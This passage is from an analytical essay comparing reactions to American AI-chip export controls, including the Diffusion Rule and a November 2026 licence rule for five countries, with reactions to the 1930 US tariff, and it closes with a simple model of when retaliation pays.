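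Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September the Dutch government began requiring them for ASML's better immersion machines, which project light through a film of water to print finer circuits, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models. Neither government named China in its rules. In return for their cooperation, Washington exempted both countries when it extended its control over foreign-made tools in December 2024. Triolo writes that the American rules "dragged in" the two countries along with South Korea. Their companies wanted the Chinese sales, much as companies in CoCom's member countries had wanted Soviet ones.

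More states put up barriers after the United States acted, as the 1930 model predicts, but against the country Washington had targeted. In 1930, by contrast, no other country helped the United States keep out Canadian eggs.

China's treatment of Japan and the Netherlands was fairly mild. In April 2023 Foreign Minister Qin Gang reminded his Japanese counterpart that Washington had once suppressed Japan's own chip industry, and said a blockade would only make China more determined to rely on itself. Three days after the Dutch rule, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. This affected both countries because they were large buyers, but the requirement applied to all other countries too. In September 2024 press reports said that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its chip controls further, and that Toyota feared for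 its supply of minerals. Beijing banned sales of dual-use goods to Japanese military users in January 2026, but it did so in response to the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

China also kept buying from ASML. Its share of the company's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to about 36 per cent in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers stocked up on the machines they could still get. Spain could shut out American cars in 1930 because it could buy British and German ones instead, but Chinese chipmakers had no other supplier of immersion machines.

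China's harshest measure against either country had a different trigger. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a blacklisted Chinese owner. It said it feared the owner was moving production and know-how out of Europe. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the chips the company makes in Europe. The chips are cheap and simple, but cars need them, and Honda had to halt production at a plant in Mexico. China began allowing civilian shipments after the Busan summit, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November.

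China's response was close to retaliation in kind, since it withheld the ordinary chips it supplies to the West. Triolo blames the American subsidiaries rule for the dispute. The Dutch denied acting for Washington, and their own seizure of control over a Chinese-owned company probably provoked China more directly. Still, the case shows that Beijing will retaliate hard against a smaller state when it can do so without losing machines it needs.

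### The AI Diffusion Rule

The American measure closest in breadth to the 1930 tariff was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. It sorted all countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most capable unpublished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan | No national cap | Mostly no licence needed |
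| Second | About 120 countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil | National cap, with extra room for approved companies | Licence usually needed |
| Third | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The cap for each second-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the November 2026 rule also uses, for the years 2025 to 2027 together. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so a country could import roughly

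790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

such chips, or about twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington on security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count against the cap. A company based in a second-tier country could apply for approved status and buy up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Approved companies from the first tier, chiefly the big American cloud providers, could keep no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country. A provider with a million H100s could therefore put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

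The limits on model weights applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, except open-weight models. These limits mattered much less to most governments than the limits on chips.

The rule placed 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the second tier. On the day it was published, two EU commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland and Switzerland raised the matter with American officials. Nvidia also attacked the rule, and Microsoft warned that it would push second-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers.

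No government is known to have retaliated. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly because of the damage to relations with dozens of countries.

This is weaker evidence against the 1930 model than it looks, because the Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect. The right comparison is with the months before Hoover signed the tariff, when dozens of governments protested and hardly any retaliated. Canada, however, did retaliate in those months, before its exporters had lost anything. The politics in Washington also differed. Congress passed the tariff despite the protests, whereas the administration that issued the Diffusion Rule left office a week later, and powerful American companies lobbied against the rule. Foreign complaints probably helped to end it, though Nvidia's lobbying and the change of president might well have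 been enough.

### The five countries of November 2026

The remote-access rule's licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is a better test because it took effect within days. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the stated reason for the requirement, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up in China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also includes a warning that the Commerce Department may punish countries that tolerate evasion, possibly with import restrictions.

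The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government could facilitate American checks on how companies there use their chips, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. That same day, Singapore's digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore. Singapore has less at stake than its trade figures suggest, because Nvidia books 22 per cent of its revenue there but only about 1 per cent of the chips are used in the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage the loss of transit trade.

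By 1 December Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, was praising Singapore's cooperation and saying it could set the standard for trusted data centres (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). Singapore does not appear to have won an exemption yet.

Malaysia has more to lose. It has drawn almost $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Even before the rule appeared, bankers were saying that about half of the financing deals for planned centres had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply. His ministry later asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysian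 officials lacked the records needed to enforce the American controls, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This request suggests that Malaysia is not planning a reprisal.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was a little more defiant. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had concerns about the rule and would refuse any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) also reports that he accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American firms could go only to the United States, saying that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its electronics industry. The November rule imposes neither condition, since its licence requirement concerns chips arriving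 in Malaysia.

Indonesia's government said in late November that it had prepared its own response, according to Opik's *Soal Pengetatan AS Atas Ekspor Cip dan Server AI* (2026). By 1 December the United States was offering to set up secure export cooperation with Indonesia, Antara News reported in *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

In Brazil, President Lula's government first assessed the impact of the US rule restricting chip sales to the country, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The economist Igor Lucena told Galão (2026), in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, that the rule could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil. That seems premature. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the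 rule is a licence requirement, not an embargo, although it could affect a planned federal supercomputer. Since April 2025, Brazil has had a law that allows it to respond to unilateral trade barriers, but it is not known to have used it over chips.

None of the five governments is known to have retaliated by early December. The strongest objection on their behalf came from China's foreign ministry, which accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua. The five governments had had less than three weeks to respond, and the public can comment on the rule until about mid-January 2027, which gives any government hoping for better terms a reason to avoid antagonizing the United States. But China answered several American measures within days, and Spain took only five weeks to retaliate in 1930.

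### Why a dependent state protests and does not retaliate

These countries have some means of retaliating. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, Brazil produces about nine-tenths of its niobium (a metal that strengthens steel), and Malaysia packages and tests a significant share of the world's chips. Each could try restricting exports, as China did with gallium.

These countries lack a good reason to risk retaliating. A country that answers a tariff with a tariff gives up some imports, usually of things it can make at home or buy elsewhere, but one that retaliates against chip controls risks losing the chips it still gets. Lucena thinks Brazil could not make the most advanced chips and could hardly import them from anyone else. An Indonesian deputy minister said in July that his country was "nowhere" in the AI supply chain (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply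 chain, deputy minister says*).

The design of the US rule further weakens the case for retaliation. Washington grants licences and exemptions to countries and companies one at a time, so a government that cooperates can hope for better terms than its neighbours. The 1930 tariff charged friendly and unfriendly countries the same rates, so Canada could not get lower ones by staying quiet. The exemption for American companies also allows the new data centres to be built if Americans own them. Local operators lose out, but the electricity contracts, construction jobs and foreign investment can continue, which splits the domestic lobby that would otherwise demand a reprisal.

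### What they do instead

Countries that don't retaliate most often bargain instead, and the United Arab Emirates has done so most successfully. It was in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule. By 2024 its leading AI company, G42, had agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. The week BIS withdrew the rule, President Trump announced in Abu Dhabi that the two countries would build a huge data-centre campus there with American chips. G42 changed suppliers, as one might expect from the 1930 model, but it moved towards the country restricting sales.

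Governments also pay for their own computing power. In February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Rule, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Officials present such programmes as a way to depend less on foreign cloud companies. They may achieve that, but the chips inside are mostly American. In August 2025 the EU said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work towards security rules like those of the United States, which brought the commissioners who had complained in January closer to the American system. Triolo thinks efforts to duplicate supply chains divert limited resources and reduce innovation.

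Brazil is hedging more openly between American and Chinese suppliers. On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported a plan to spend about 2 billion reais on two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later the government announced a 2.5 billion real package that included a supercomputer, chip development and a large Chinese partner, according to the same newspaper's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026).

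### Are buyers switching to China?

The best evidence of a switch since the November rule also comes from Brazil. Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* on 3 December that Serpro, the state company that runs the federal government's computer systems, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it. The rule may have strengthened Huawei's position without being the reason Brazil considered its equipment. Serpro would have had to move very fast to begin and complete its tests in the seventeen days after the rule, and Brazil had been planning to buy from both sides since August.

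Canada's turn towards British goods after 1930 raises the same difficulty, because trade within the Commonwealth was growing before the American tariff. But Canada's switch was much easier than a switch to Chinese chips would be now. Britain already made most of what Canadians wanted, and Canada could encourage the change by cutting duties on 270 kinds of Empire goods. Huawei cannot make enough AI chips for its Chinese customers, let alone for Brazil's. American law can also restrict which chips foreign buyers use, whereas the tariff did not restrict what Canadians bought from Britain. On the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

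Malaysia seems to have felt that pressure. In May 2025, about a week after the warning, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy thousands of Ascend chips, and her office retracted the statement the next day. The Brazilian talks could end the same way. There are not yet any trade figures like those that show the collapse of American egg sales to Canada.

Buyers have switched models more readily than chips. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme based a new version of its South-East Asian language model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Earlier versions had used American models. Its developers could download Qwen free and run it on Nvidia processors. They chose it largely because it handles Asian languages well, so American restrictions do not explain the decision. The switch shows, however, that a government can adopt Chinese models and remain a "trusted" customer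 for American chips.

### If Chinese chips were good enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the restraint is temporary. If these countries keep quiet only because they need American chips, they will start objecting once China can supply chips instead. An example with invented numbers helps show how far that conclusion follows.

Suppose that unrestricted American chips are worth 10 to a country, and American chips under licence are worth 8. Chinese chips are worth *s*. If the country retaliates, it pays a cost of 0.5. There is a probability *r* that Washington lifts the rule, and a probability of 0.3 that Washington cuts the country off, leaving it with Chinese chips. Otherwise nothing changes. As long as *s* is no more than 8, retaliation pays when

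10*r* + 0.3*s* + 8(0.7 − *r*) − 0.5 > 8, or 2*r* > 0.5 + 0.3(8 − *s*).

If *s* is more than 8, the country would switch to Chinese chips anyway, so being cut off wouldn't leave it worse off. In that case, retaliation is worthwhile only when *r*(10 − *s*) > 0.5.

| Value of Chinese chips (*s*) | Chance of success needed for retaliation to pay |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 100 per cent, so never |
| 7 | 40 per cent |
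| 8 | 25 per cent |
| 9 | 50 per cent |

The sceptic is right that retaliation goes from pointless to plausible as Chinese chips improve from 3 to 8. Past 8, it becomes less attractive again, because a country that can buy good chips from Huawei has less to win back. The danger to Washington would then be lost customers, as Microsoft warned in 2025, rather than a wave of reprisals.

Two things complicate this. First, *s* differs by use. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of the best chips, where Huawei is weakest, while running existing models for government offices takes much less. Serpro is probably doing the latter, so public agencies may leave American suppliers well before AI companies do. Second, the numbers don't account for anger. Mitchener and colleagues found that more democratic countries were likelier to respond to the 1930 tariff, and Canadian voters elected a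 man who promised to blast his way into foreign markets. A Brazilian or Malaysian politician might find a similar promise useful even if the calculation weighed against retaliating. So far, Anwar has instead told parliament about Google's $15 billion project in Malaysia.
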